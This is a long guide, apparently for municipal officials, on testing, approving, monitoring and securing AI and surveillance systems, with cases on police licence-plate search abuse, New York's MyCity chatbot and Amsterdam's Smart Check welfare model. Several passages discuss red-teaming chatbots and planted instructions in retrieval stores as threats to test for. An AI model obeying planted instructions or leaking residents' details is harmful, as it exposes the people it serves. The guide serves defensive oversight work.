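A log of licence-plate searches usually contains the officer's name, agency, time and stated reason, according to the Florida radio station WSLR. A reviewer can use a spreadsheet to count the searches by user, vehicle and month, since reading every entry is impractical. Officers in Norfolk, Virginia, for example, ran 230,000 searches in two years, or about 9,600 a month.

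The Haines City officer searched for the same car 717 times over 22 months, an average of about 33 times a month. The monthly figures that WSB-TV reported are more revealing than this average.

| Period | Searches for the wife's car |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | 86 |
| September 2025 | 280 |
| October 2025 | 72 |
| November 2025 | 104 |
| December 2025 | 68 |
| The other 17 months combined | 107 |

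A rule that flagged more than ten searches by one user for one vehicle in a month would have caught all five listed months. Anyone running the count on 1 September 2025 would have found the 86 searches from August. At least 524 of the 717 searches, or 73 percent, came later.

A high count justifies a closer look but doesn't prove misuse, because detectives may have good reasons to search for the same car repeatedly. The following results are invented to show what a month's review in the example city might find.

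| User | Searches for one vehicle | Off duty | What the reviewer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | 46 | 19 | Six different reasons, and no case file that mentions the car |
| Detective B | 38 | 0 | An open robbery case that names the car |
| Officer C | 12 | 12 | The officer's own car |
| Vendor engineer D | 14 | Unknown | No support request |

Officer A needs an immediate investigation and Detective B needs none. Officer C may have been curious or testing the system, but it was still private use. The reviewer should suspend the vendor engineer's account until the company explains the searches.

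Someone who knows the threshold can stay below it, so the reviewer needs several counts. One count should total all searches for a vehicle, regardless of who ran them. In Hall County, Georgia, a deputy resigned after running ten unauthorised searches on behalf of a co-worker who had no access. Another count should combine searches for related vehicles. 404 Media's *Cops Keep Getting Arrested for Using Flock to Stalk People* describes an officer who searched for his ex-girlfriend's plate at least 69 times, her mother's 24 times and her father's 15 times.

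The review must also include alert lists and searches by description. An officer who adds a car to an alert list is notified whenever a camera detects it, so a single entry can let the officer follow the car for months. An officer who searches by description, such as for a white van with a particular sticker, may never type a plate number.

An officer may need only one improper search to find someone who has moved to escape abuse, and counting searches won't catch it. The reviewer should also pick some searches at random each month and ask for the case file behind each. If 1 percent of searches are improper, a random sample of 50 has about a 40 percent chance of including at least one. The sample will miss many searches, but officers will know that any search may be checked.

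The reviewer should work outside the police chain of command. The Institute for Justice lists police chiefs among the accused, and in Creve Coeur, Illinois, both the chief and his deputy resigned. In Milwaukee, the department assigned a detective to investigate another officer for misuse, and the detective's own alleged misuse later came to light.

The reviewer also needs a log that identifies users. Wheelfront, a minor website, reports that Flock anonymised searches in its audit logs in December 2025. This may not apply to every version of the log, but a city can check whether its own copy identifies each user by name or by a permanent code.

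### Why a typed reason is weak evidence

The log is meant to be a check on the people who search the system, but those same people type in the reasons for their searches. Software can require an entry but can't verify that it is true. In Norfolk, "cj", "stolen" and "inv" were the reasons entered for nearly a third of all searches, and one officer repeatedly typed "la la la la" without anyone noticing.

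Rejecting nonsensical search reasons wouldn't solve the problem, because false reasons can look plausible. The reasons in the Haines City log looked like ordinary police work, and a Wisconsin officer who tracked his girlfriend labelled his searches as "welfare" checks. Marlow, of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), says officers got past an earlier Flock filter for prohibited searches by entering "investigation" or "hehehe". The company later replaced the text box with a menu, which gives dishonest users a list of acceptable reasons to choose from.

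A case number is better, because the reviewer can open the file and see whether it mentions the vehicle. Flock will require one for every police search by the end of 2026, except in emergencies, which an administrator must review. But the number helps only if someone checks it. The sheriff of Sumter County, Florida, said a detective had used unrelated case numbers to disguise personal searches. The city could link the search software to its case records and flag any search whose case file doesn't contain the plate. Some honest searches would be flagged too, particularly early in an investigation, so a person should review each one before anyone accuses the officer.

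### Testing the automatic review

In April 2026, Flock introduced Audit Assistance, a tool that looks for unusual activity, such as searches for one plate under several case numbers. More than a third of customers had adopted it by August. Fortune (2026) reports that Flock will require it for all police customers by 1 January, and that the system will lock out users whose behaviour looks abnormal until their department reviews it. The sheriff of Bibb County, Georgia, credited the tool with uncovering misuse by three former deputies (Techlicious, 2026).

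These successes don't show how much the tool misses. Marlow points out that nobody has evaluated it independently, so it could be catching 95 percent of offenders or 5 percent. It is also unclear how much the tool contributed to some of the successes. The title of Flock Safety's *Flock’s Audit Assistance Surfaces License Plate Reader Misuse in Albany, Georgia* (2026) attributes the discovery to the tool, but the statement says that the five arrests followed an internal police audit and that Flock's records helped.

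A city can run a small test with municipal cars and a few authorised staff. One person searches for the first car 40 times in a month. Four others share 40 searches for a second car, and another person adds a third car to an alert list. The city's lawyer approves and records the plan, but the people who review alerts don't know about it in advance. The city then records which patterns the tool flagged, how long each flag took, and whether anyone acted on it. If the tool catches only the first pattern, the reviewer has to keep counting the other two by hand.

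## Deciding whether the evidence justifies deployment

A city can't decide whether to use a system from test results alone. In the invented test of the staff assistant, 7 percent of attacks caused it to give the caseworker a false summary. One manager might accept that rate because caseworkers can still read the original emails, while another might not. If managers see the results before deciding what rate is acceptable, whoever most wants the product will probably win the argument.

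### Setting thresholds before the test

A threshold is the result a system must reach before the city will use it. It should give a number, say what the number is a share of, and state what happens if the system misses it. The example city might choose these:

| System | Threshold | If the system misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Website chatbot | Correct answers to 95% of all test questions, with a refusal to answer a proper question counted as wrong | Launch only for subjects that pass |
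| Website chatbot | No bad answer in 300 questions about benefits, housing or legal deadlines | Send those questions to staff |
| Benefit risk score | Finds more violations per 100 checks than caseworkers do now | Keep the present process |
| Staff assistant | No resident's details sent to an outsider in 300 different attacks | Buy the version that only drafts |

These thresholds are judgements, and a city can sensibly choose them by testing the service the system would replace. If staff on the city's phone line get 90 of 100 questions right, a 95 percent accuracy threshold may be too strict for the chatbot. Accuracy and security need separate thresholds, because good answers about library opening hours don't make up for a leaked address.

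### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to answer business owners' questions. Allen reports in *New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break laws* that the city called it a pilot. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024) quotes the head of a company that worked on it, who said the question in every conversation with the city's small business commissioner was "How do we get to yes?" The commissioner said government could not risk losing people's trust "even one time".

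No chatbot could meet that standard. In 2024 reporters found that New York City's chatbot told employers they could take a cut of workers' tips and told shops they could refuse cash, both of which are illegal there. The city added warnings and kept it running, and in March 2025 extended it to general questions about public services.

The city comptroller, an elected official who audits city agencies, examined the chatbot as part of a wider audit of the MyCity website. The technology office told the auditors that the chatbot was more than 95 percent accurate every week and almost never invented an answer. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) gives much worse figures, based on the office's own data.

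| Figure | Share of what | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Over 95% accurate | Questions the office labelled as recorded | Questions missing from that count |
| 84.8% to 92.7% accurate (August 2025) | All questions asked | Whether some questions deserved no answer |
| About 2.25% negative feedback | All responses | What users who left no rating thought |
| 71% negative feedback (July and August 2025) | The 70 users who left a rating | Whether they resemble the other users |
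| 23 of 48 questions unanswered | Questions the office analysed and thought the chatbot should answer | How the office chose the 48 |

The first two figures differ because the office used different denominators. Suppose residents ask 1,000 questions, the system records 900 of them with a response, and 860 of those responses are accurate. The accuracy is 96 percent of the recorded questions but 86 percent of all questions, which include the 100 from residents who left without an answer.

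The auditors' lower figures may be slight underestimates, because some of the missing questions could have been spam or unrelated to city services. The audit doesn't give the number of such questions. Both figures rely on the office's own judgement of which answers were accurate. The office also left answers it graded "Room for Improvement" out of its accuracy rate. If it removed them from the total instead of counting them as inaccurate, both rates are too high.

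### What 70 ratings can show

In July and August 2025, users asked more than 2,200 questions. Only 70 users rated an answer, 50 of them negatively. Dividing 50 by 2,200 gives 2.3 percent, which is close to the office's figure. But that is the rate of dissatisfaction only if every dissatisfied user left a rating, which is unlikely when so few users left one.

The auditors' 71 percent correctly describes the people who rated an answer. It would also describe everyone else if satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to leave a rating, but dissatisfied users often have more reason to leave one. Suppose users disliked 500 of 2,200 answers, or 23 percent. If they rated one in ten of the answers they disliked and one in 85 of the rest, there would be 50 negative ratings and 20 positive ones, as in New York. The ratings fit a wide range of true dissatisfaction rates, and the city can't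 narrow that range without asking some of the users who didn't leave a rating.

Satisfaction is also a poor measure of accuracy. If the chatbot wrongly tells an employer that he may keep his workers' tips, he might well give it a thumbs up. To measure accuracy, the city should draw a few hundred questions at random from everything residents asked, including questions that got no answer, and have staff who know the rules mark the responses.

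### Repeated questions and a one-page test

When the auditors asked the chatbot about trash disposal for a restaurant, it replied that it had no information, but it gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question. A question about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old" failed, but it worked with "5 year old kid". Even writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could change the result. The auditors said such differences may particularly affect people with learning disabilities and those who speak English as a second language.

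In its reply, published with the audit (New York City Comptroller, 2025), the technology office accused the auditors of relying on "isolated examples without proportional context" and of lacking technical expertise. It also said that generative AI can, by its nature, give different answers to the same question. The objection about isolated examples is partly right. The auditors chose their questions, so the failures they found can't show how often the chatbot failed, and they acknowledge that their results can't be projected to the whole system.

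But a single example can disprove a claim that something never happens. The auditors said the office's August report recorded no inconsistent responses, but they got conflicting answers by asking the same question twice. That makes the report less reliable as evidence for the 95 percent figure. If variation is part of the technology, the city should measure it, for instance by asking each of 100 questions five times and counting how many get conflicting answers.

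The auditors also recommended red-teaming. The office replied that it already did this and offered a one-page summary of a 2023 test. The summary was too brief to show whether the testers had looked for inaccurate or inconsistent answers, or how often they had tested. The test also predates the chatbot's expansion in March 2025, so it can't cover the added material. The office's other evidence was its weekly review of responses, which is useful but isn't red-teaming, because most residents asking about parking are not trying to make the chatbot fail.

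### A threshold that settled nothing

New York did have written thresholds for the website's speed. Its policy required pages to respond within 3 seconds on average and within 5 seconds in 90 percent of cases, and two kinds of manager had to approve the results before launch. For pages based on forms or web services, the limits were 30 and 50 seconds.

The office's own tests showed that the chat feature took more than 24 seconds to load. The auditors applied the policy's 3-second limit and called this a failure, while the office applied the 30-second limit and called it a pass. The auditors have the better argument, since a user who opens the chat window has not yet submitted anything. Recording each page's category before the test would have prevented the dispute. Neither the audit nor the office's reply mentions a comparable threshold for the accuracy of the chatbot's answers.

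The New York City Comptroller's *MyCity Portal Development and Implementation* (2025), a short summary, records that the office disagreed with all seven of the audit's recommendations and chose to change nothing. The office had no plans to end the chatbot's "beta" testing, although the chatbot had been answering the public for more than two years. A beta label warns users that answers may be wrong, but they still have to work out which ones.

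A month later, in January 2026, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that a member of his transition team had seen its earlier coverage and suggested the chatbot as a possible saving. By 4 February the city had taken it down and posted a notice that the beta test had ended. The mayor cited cost and usefulness, and it is unclear from the coverage whether the audit influenced him. A 2025 law also required the city to create an office to assess the risks of its algorithms, but City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) found no sign of the office in July, after the deadline.

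### How many questions are enough

A test with no failures still leaves room for some, as in the camera and staff-assistant tests. To work out how much room, suppose a chatbot gives a bad answer with probability p. If the test questions are independent, the chance of seeing no bad answers in n of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest plausible failure rate, p, after a perfect result, the tester sets the chance of that result at 5 percent and solves for p. For 300 questions, the answer is about 1 percent. If the true rate were any higher, a perfect result would happen less than 5 percent of the time. Statisticians call this figure the upper limit at 95 percent confidence. The true rate could also be zero.

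The table applies the limit to 2,200 questions, roughly what New York's chatbot received in two months.

| Test questions, all answered well | Highest plausible failure rate | Bad answers in 2,200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 209 |
| 100 | 3% | 65 |
| 300 | 1% | 22 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 7 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 |

Whether 22 bad answers are acceptable depends on what they are about. The city may decide that the convenience is worth 22 wrong opening times for a swimming pool, but it probably won't if the answers tell 22 families that they have missed a deadline for rent support when they haven't.

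A small test with a strict threshold can also reject a good system. A chatbot that fails on only 0.5 percent of questions has a 78 percent chance of giving at least one bad answer in 300, so it would pass a test that allows none only 22 percent of the time. With 1,000 questions, the city could allow up to four bad answers and still conclude that the true rate is below 1 percent. The same chatbot would then pass about 44 percent of the time. The larger test takes more staff time, but it is fairer to the vendor and no easier to pass for a chatbot that fails too often.

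These calculations work only if the test questions resemble what residents will ask, including their spelling mistakes and different languages. If the contractor fixes the failures and repeats the same test, the results show whether the fixes worked on those questions, but the city needs new questions to estimate the failure rate again.

Random questions are also a poor test of the risk from a determined attacker, who doesn't choose questions at random. Suppose one wording in 10,000 makes the chatbot reveal something private. A test of 300 random questions has about a 3 percent chance of including such a wording, but an attacker who finds one can use it repeatedly. The city therefore also needs the attack success rates from red-teaming, and should never average them with the results for ordinary questions.

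### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam spent several years developing Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation, and dropped it after a pilot. The city had hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those cases. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three news organisations, reports that the city expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

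The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. It was trained on 3,400 past investigations. Any application scoring above 0.56 went for further investigation, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

The city also had to decide how to define fairness, and the same model could pass or fail depending on the definition. The original version wrongly flagged 17.7 percent of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7 percent of all Dutch applicants, so it seemed biased against non-Dutch people. But among the applicants it flagged, 39.6 percent of the Dutch and 33.3 percent of the non-Dutch had done nothing that needed investigating, so the Dutch were worse off by that measure. Amsterdam chose the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations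 evenly.

Before the pilot, the city ran the model on about 11 months of earlier applications. Staff rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors in the same way, which many governments don't do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

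The developers then changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applicants whose cases had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to Western nationals and less to others. They did the reverse among applicants whose cases had not deserved it. The gap between nationalities almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers.

In the summer of 2023 the city used the revised model on nearly 1,600 new applications. It ran this pilot to test whether the model could treat applicants without bias and do better than caseworkers. The model sent more people for investigation than the old process did, and was about as good at choosing them. Women were now 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman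 responsible for social affairs, told the council he had decided to stop the pilot. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy.

### What the pilot proved

Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* concludes that Amsterdam's Smart Check model was "both biased and ineffective". *Project overview*, on the city's research platform openresearch.amsterdam, says the pilot had positive results on the chosen measures and ended because of the city council's concerns. The national Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry lists Smart Check as out of use but still says it picks cases better than staff do, a claim the city made before the pilot.

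The detailed results support Lighthouse Reports on the main point, because the model did not achieve the city's aim of fewer and better-chosen investigations. Groot Wassink also gave bias as a reason for stopping, which is hard to reconcile with a successful pilot. But the published accounts give no numerical threshold for either of the pilot's two questions, so people could later disagree about whether the model had passed.

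The evidence that a model like this could never work is much weaker. More than half of the past cases in the training data had deserved investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of the people on benefits. Lighthouse Reports therefore thinks the cut-off of 0.56 was too low. That would explain the extra investigations and would have been easy to correct, but the new bias is harder to explain.

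Some of the gap between the error rates for men and women could be chance. Suppose, for illustration, that the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men. If the rate for women was 22 percent higher, it wrongly flagged about 98 of them. Even if the model treated both groups identically, a gap at least that large would appear in about 15 percent of such pilots. Lighthouse Reports has published the real counts, so anyone can repeat the calculation with them. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (2025) proposes a formal test for the same problem, which compares a group's result with the range of results a reference group would produce.

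The problem gets worse as the groups get smaller. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model could look fair to migrants overall and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in particular postcodes. A pilot of 1,600 applications may include only a few dozen people from such a group.

The accounts also differ on whether the pilot allowed a proper comparison between the model and caseworkers. According to the joint investigation, a human reviewed the same applications as the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' selection, so the city could no longer compare the two. Both accounts may be right if staff checked the applications the model had flagged but nobody made an independent first selection. In that case, the city could compare the model only with caseworkers' earlier results, on different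 applicants.

The project's manager wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model. The Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients, had opposed it before the pilot began. The Council argued that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent and that scoring everyone was disproportionate, an objection that no test result could answer. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, criticised the decision to stop. He said the city had chosen to return to caseworkers whose decisions it had already found to be biased.

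Groot Wassink's decision was reasonable on the evidence he had. The model had shown no clear benefit, and more testing would have meant more needless investigations of people applying for basic income. Berkers is right that this doesn't make the old process fair, and a city that stops a pilot for bias should apply the same test to its staff.

### Designing a limited pilot

A pilot should put few people at risk and still produce enough results to decide whether to deploy the system. To test the risk score, the example city could randomly split 2,000 new claims into two halves, with the model selecting which claims to check in one half and caseworkers selecting them in the other. It should also check some of the unselected claims from each half to find out what each method misses. Vethman, Schaaphok and colleagues, in *Random Sample as a Pre-pilot Evaluation of Benefits and Risks for AI*, propose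 using a random sample even before a pilot starts.

Even this pilot would detect only a large improvement. If each half of the pilot produced 70 checks and about 50% of them found a violation, chance alone could move either half's violation rate by 12 percentage points. The city can run the pilot for longer, or accept that it will detect serious failures but not small differences.

The pilot plan should include an end date on which the system switches off unless someone approves it again. It also needs rules for stopping early, for example after one confirmed leak of a resident's details. People the pilot harms should get a quick remedy, so that a family whose rent money arrives late because of a mistaken check doesn't have to wait until the evaluation for help.

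### Signing the decision

One named official should decide whether to accept the risk that remains after testing. That official should have the power to refuse, which usually rules out the project's manager, and should answer to the residents who would bear the harm. In Amsterdam, Groot Wassink announced the decision himself and later explained it to the council. The MyCity audit does not name anyone who decided that the chatbot's error rate was acceptable.

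The written reason can fit on a page. It should record the version tested, each threshold beside its result, what nobody tested, and any objection from the testers or the security staff. For the example city's chatbot, it might read like this:

> The chatbot answered 372 of 400 test questions correctly (93 percent, below the 95 percent threshold). Twenty of the 28 failures concerned benefits. I approve a three-month pilot for questions about parking, refuse and libraries. Staff will answer questions about benefits. We have not tested the chatbot in Arabic, so the Arabic page will show the phone number instead. This approval ends if the developer changes the model.

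Excluding the questions about benefits leaves 8 failures. If the test included 100 of those questions, the chatbot answered 292 of the other 300 correctly, or 97 percent, which is above the threshold. But the official chose the subjects after seeing which ones the chatbot had failed on, so this figure may overstate its accuracy. The testers should ask the chatbot new questions about parking, refuse and libraries before the pilot starts.

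## Monitoring a live system and responding to incidents

The approval for the example city's chatbot ends if the developer changes the model, because the test results describe a version that residents no longer use. An approval can also go out of date even if the vendor changes nothing. The risk score learned from claims up to 2024, and if rents have risen by a fifth since then, ordinary families may now look like the unusual cases in those older claims. Researchers may also publish an attack that nobody knew about when the city tested the product.

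Staff also find new uses for a system. *Flock Camera Logs Reveal Police Loitering Searches* (Corvin, 2026) reports, from 1,200 camera logs, that police used loitering labels to pull footage of people in cars and on foot. A council that approved cameras to find stolen cars may never have considered that use.

### When to test again

Few cities have the staff to repeat every test after every change. The table matches the test to the change.

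| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The developer replaces the chatbot's language model | All question and attack tests, before residents use the new model if the contract allows it |
| The contractor edits the standing instructions or a filter | The fixed sets of questions and attacks |
| Staff add a new kind of document to the retrieval store | Tests with planted instructions, and a search for personal details |
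| The council changes a benefit rule | Checks of the affected fields and labels, then a new comparison with caseworkers |
| The camera company updates its software | The clean-plate baseline, and a check of the sharing settings |
| A system gains a function, a connection or a new use | The threat model and triage score, then the tests that the new score requires |
| Someone publishes an attack on the same product | That attack, run by a specialist on a separate copy |
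| An incident occurs, or 12 months pass | The full set |

Officers who want to search plate records for loiterers need a new approval, even though the software is the same, because this use puts different people at risk.

A vendor may forget to announce a change. As a cheap safeguard, a program can send the chatbot the same 20 questions every morning and alert the web manager if many answers change at once. Some answers will vary even when the system hasn't changed, so the program should run for two weeks first to show how much variation is normal.

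### What to watch

The alert levels below are starting points, which the city should adjust once it knows how often they raise false alarms.

| System | Signal | Alert level | Who reads it, and how often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit risk score | Share of each age, district and language group sent for checks | A quarter above or below the share at approval | Benefits analyst, monthly |
| Benefit risk score | Violations among low-scoring claims checked at random | Twice the rate at approval | Benefits analyst, quarterly |
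| Benefit risk score | Hash of the model file | Any unexplained change | Security staff, daily and automatic |
| Website chatbot | Wrong answers among 100 picked at random | Eight or more | Web manager, weekly |
| Website chatbot | Messages from one connection | More than 200 in an hour | Security staff, automatic |
| Licence-plate readers | Share of alerts that are misreads | Ten percentage points above normal | Head of police records, weekly |
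| Licence-plate readers | Searches by one user for one vehicle | More than ten in a month | Reviewer outside the police, weekly |
| Licence-plate readers | Cameras that stop responding, or logins from unfamiliar places | Any | Security staff, same day |

The chatbot's alert level of eight wrong answers a week is based on its test results, in which it got about 3 percent of the questions about parking, refuse and libraries wrong. If that rate holds, staff who mark 100 answers a week will usually find about three wrong. They will find eight or more in only about 1 percent of weeks, or roughly one false alarm every two years. If the failure rate rises to 10 percent, they have a 79 percent chance of noticing in the first week. If it only doubles to 6 percent, the chance is about 25 percent a week, so noticing takes four weeks on average. An alert level of six would cut this to about two weeks,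 but would cause a false alarm about every three months.

The risk score has to be monitored in two ways because its data can drift in two ways. Claimants or their rents can change, which the analyst can see in the monthly figures. High rent can also stop being a sign of a violation, which the office can learn only by checking claims and recording the results. Some of these claims should be picked at random, because if the office checked only high-scoring claims, it would never find out what the model had begun to miss. The random checks find few violations, so a rise from two to four may be chance, and the analyst should also look at the total for the past year.

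Weekly reading is too slow for a system that acts by itself. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports a warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its partners that AI agents can act faster than people can review their actions. If the city lets its chatbot cancel appointments, the booking program should stop accepting cancellations after, say, 20 in ten minutes, and alert a person.

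### Keeping logs without building another sensitive database

Logs help the city find misuse, but they also contain information that a thief would want. A chatbot's logs can include what residents tell it about debts, illness and violence at home, and a police search log shows whom officers are interested in.

The city can delete the chatbot's full conversations after 30 days and keep only the monthly counts and the weekly samples with personal details removed. For the risk score, it should keep each claim's inputs, the model version and the resulting score for as long as the claimant can appeal, because nobody can recalculate a faulty decision without these records.

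A city should keep search logs much longer than plate records. The Haines City officer's last recorded search for his wife's car was on 30 June 2026, and he told his supervisor on 10 August. If the city had deleted log entries after 30 days, none of his 717 searches would have remained by then. A city can therefore sensibly keep records of drivers' movements for seven days and records of officers' searches for three years. It should also log the reviewer's own access to the search log, on a server that neither the police department nor the vendor administers.

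### Patching in late 2026

Randy Rose of the Center for Internet Security put disclosures of software flaws at 17,060 for October 2026, about four times the 4,274 of a year earlier (Quinlan, 2026, *AI is supercharging vulnerability discovery*). He thinks the increase comes from more people and better AI tools searching for flaws, not from worse software. He also said that attackers could not practically exploit about 90 percent of the disclosed flaws. That would leave roughly 1,700 from October, and attackers will use only some of those.

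Attacks have increased too, though perhaps for a different reason. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that UK officials said in early November that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the discoveries. Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Both statements can be true because the agency added that none of the weaknesses behind the attacks was new. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes its warning that AI can take minutes to find a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The attacks are also noisy for now, so an alert for unusual numbers of requests has a fair chance of catching them.

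The NCSC's advice became more urgent on 1 December, when it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the advice as exposing less to the internet and patching within hours. By that standard, a contract that gives the vendor seven days to fix a critical flaw allows too much time if outsiders can reach the system. The city can block outside access until the fix arrives.

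However, hasty patches can stop services. Rose's organisation tells state and local governments to expect more outages and maintenance downtime as a "new normal". City staff should install an urgent patch on one machine first, check that the service still works, and make sure they can restore the previous version. Someone also needs the authority to approve downtime at nights and weekends.

To decide what to patch first, staff need to know whether outsiders can reach a flaw, whether attackers already use it, and what it would let them see or stop. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, publishes a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, which helps staff check whether a flaw is already in use. Four invented flaws in the example city might rank as follows.

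| Flaw | Vendor's rating | Outsiders can reach it | Attackers use it | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A camera's maintenance page doesn't check passwords | Medium | Yes | Yes | Block the page now, patch within hours |
| A long message crashes the chatbot's web server | High | Yes | No | Patch within three days |
| Any member of staff can open every file on the benefits server | High | No | No | Limit access today, patch within a week |
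| An intruder could take over a disconnected test server with no real data | Critical | No | No | Patch in the monthly update |

The order is almost the reverse of the vendors' ratings, because vendors rate a flaw in general, without regard to the city's own set-up. Cameras should rank high even if they film only traffic. NCTV's *Cybersecuritybeeld Nederland 2026* (2026), a national threat assessment, reports that Russian state hackers targeted Dutch cameras reachable over the internet to collect information about military transport routes and supplies for Ukraine. A traffic camera beside the road to a port could give them such information.

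No patch removes a language model's weakness to planted instructions. The developer can offer a more resistant model, but installing it means running the full set of tests. Until it passes, the city's best protection is to reduce what the assistant can open or send.

### Responding to an incident

Suppose the benefits analyst notices that the office has checked almost none of one letting agent's claims in March. Security staff find that someone used a consultancy engineer's stolen password three weeks earlier to change a settings file, which pushed that agent's claims down the ranking. The daily comparison missed the change because it covered only the model file.

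1. **Contain.** Security staff suspend the engineer's account, replace any access keys it could reach and disconnect the risk score. They don't rebuild the server yet, because that could destroy evidence.
2. **Preserve the logs.** They pause automatic deletion, copy the logs to storage the consultancy can't reach, and tell the consultancy in writing to keep its own.
3. **Switch to a manual service.** Caseworkers select claims the way they did before the model arrived, plus some at random. They can do this only if someone wrote the old method down.
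4. **Find the people affected.** The analyst scores the 750 claims from those three weeks again with the approved settings. Of the 75 claims the office checked, 69 would have been on the list anyway. Six households faced a check because the agent's claims had dropped below theirs, and six of the agent's claims escaped one. The access log shows that the intruder also opened 210 claim files.
5. **Notify.** The city tells the 210 claimants what the intruder saw and tells the six households why their money was late. In the EU it normally has 72 hours from learning of a personal-data breach to inform the data protection authority, so it can't wait for step 4 to finish. US deadlines vary by state.
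6. **Correct past decisions.** The office releases any payment the mistaken checks are still holding up, and cancels penalties it imposed because a household missed a request for documents. It then checks the agent's six claims. A caseworker who wasn't involved reviews any refusal from the period.
7. **Retest.** Staff restore the approved settings, repeat the tests and add the settings file to the daily comparison. The official who approved the system decides whether to approve it again.

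If the log couldn't show which files the intruder opened, the city would have to treat every file the account could reach as exposed, and might have to write to thousands of people.

The response plan should not depend on the systems that may fail. Quinlan reports that a Microsoft outage in November cut many government organisations off from email and some from shared files and Teams. The city should therefore keep the contact list and the procedure on paper. Attackers also set up lookalike web addresses during the outages, so the city should direct residents to a phone number they already have, such as the one on their benefit letters.

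A website failure can take the chatbot offline along with the page that lists the phone number. On 21 October the websites of three Dutch municipalities, Westland, Zoetermeer and Rijswijk, were offline after warnings about flaws in the programming language PHP, according to Drimble's *Meerdere belangrijke sites in Haagse regio offline* (2026). A city that relies on a chatbot needs enough phone staff, or at least a recorded message, for such outages.

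### Knowing whether an incident concerns the city

After reporters found unprotected Flock Condor cameras in December 2025, each Flock customer had reason to ask whether its own cameras were among them. Flock declined to tell a local newspaper whether any were in North Texas, but the Dallas police confirmed that they did not use the affected type of camera, according to the Dallas Observer's *Surveillance Company Used by Local Police Agencies Exposed for Security Flaw*.

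An inventory that lists only "Flock cameras" isn't detailed enough to give such an answer. It needs the model, serial number, software version and location of every device, and the version of any AI model. Staff can then search it within minutes of a warning. The Dallas statement covers only one type of camera, so it doesn't rule out other flaws in the city's plate readers.

### Reports from outsiders

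Outside researchers found the Condor exposure, and someone with no connection to the city may also find the next weakness. A disclosure policy tells that person where to report it, which systems they may test and what they must not do, such as copy residents' records. It should promise a reply within a few days and explain when the researcher may publish. For AI systems, the policy also needs to say which failures to report as vulnerabilities. These include a prompt that makes the chatbot reveal someone's address, but a single wrong opening time can be reported to the web manager instead.

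Researchers need this clarity because testing a system without permission can break computer-crime laws, even if the researcher means well. The city can promise not to sue anyone who follows its rules or report them to the police. It can't authorise tests of the camera company's servers or the developer's model, so it should ask both vendors to accept the policy in their contracts. In 2022, the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but its policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or prevent private lawsuits. According to Stories of Purpose The Hague's *The Hague takes a stance on ethical hacking*, Dutch authorities were among the first to set clear rules for unsolicited reports.

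The Hague also invites hackers to look for vulnerabilities. On 5 October 2026, 80 professionals and 40 students took part in the seventh Hâck The Hague and submitted 125 reports. Van der Beek (2026) reports in *Hâck The Hague 2026* that the city could resolve most of them the same day, and that many concerned late updates or faulty settings at suppliers. The city's security chief, Lilian Knippenberg, said most were not critical. She did not describe the serious ones, because the city shares details only after a fix.

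The hackers used AI as a tool, and there was a prize for its best use, but it is unclear whether they attacked any of the city's AI systems. *The Hague invites ethical hackers to hack the city's systems* (Guarguaglini, 2026), the city's announcement, describes the scope as internet-connected systems of the municipality and selected partners, and doesn't mention AI. The Hague's entries in the national register on overheid.nl include SafeSpend, an online application that looks for incorrect or fraudulent payments. SafeSpend might fit that description, but neither account of the event names it. Computable reported that the 2024 event covered security cameras, traffic controls, charging points and access systems.

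The event is therefore good evidence that a city can open its systems to hackers and repair much of what they find within a day, but it doesn't show that The Hague's AI resists attack. The example city could test its AI at its own event by providing a copy of the chatbot or staff assistant containing invented residents' details, and offering a prize to anyone who extracts a particular address. It would also need people on duty to make repairs. Belgium's federal event produced 84 reports in 2024, and organisations fixed all the flaws soon afterwards, according to news.belgium.be (2025).

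### Suspending a system and leaving a vendor

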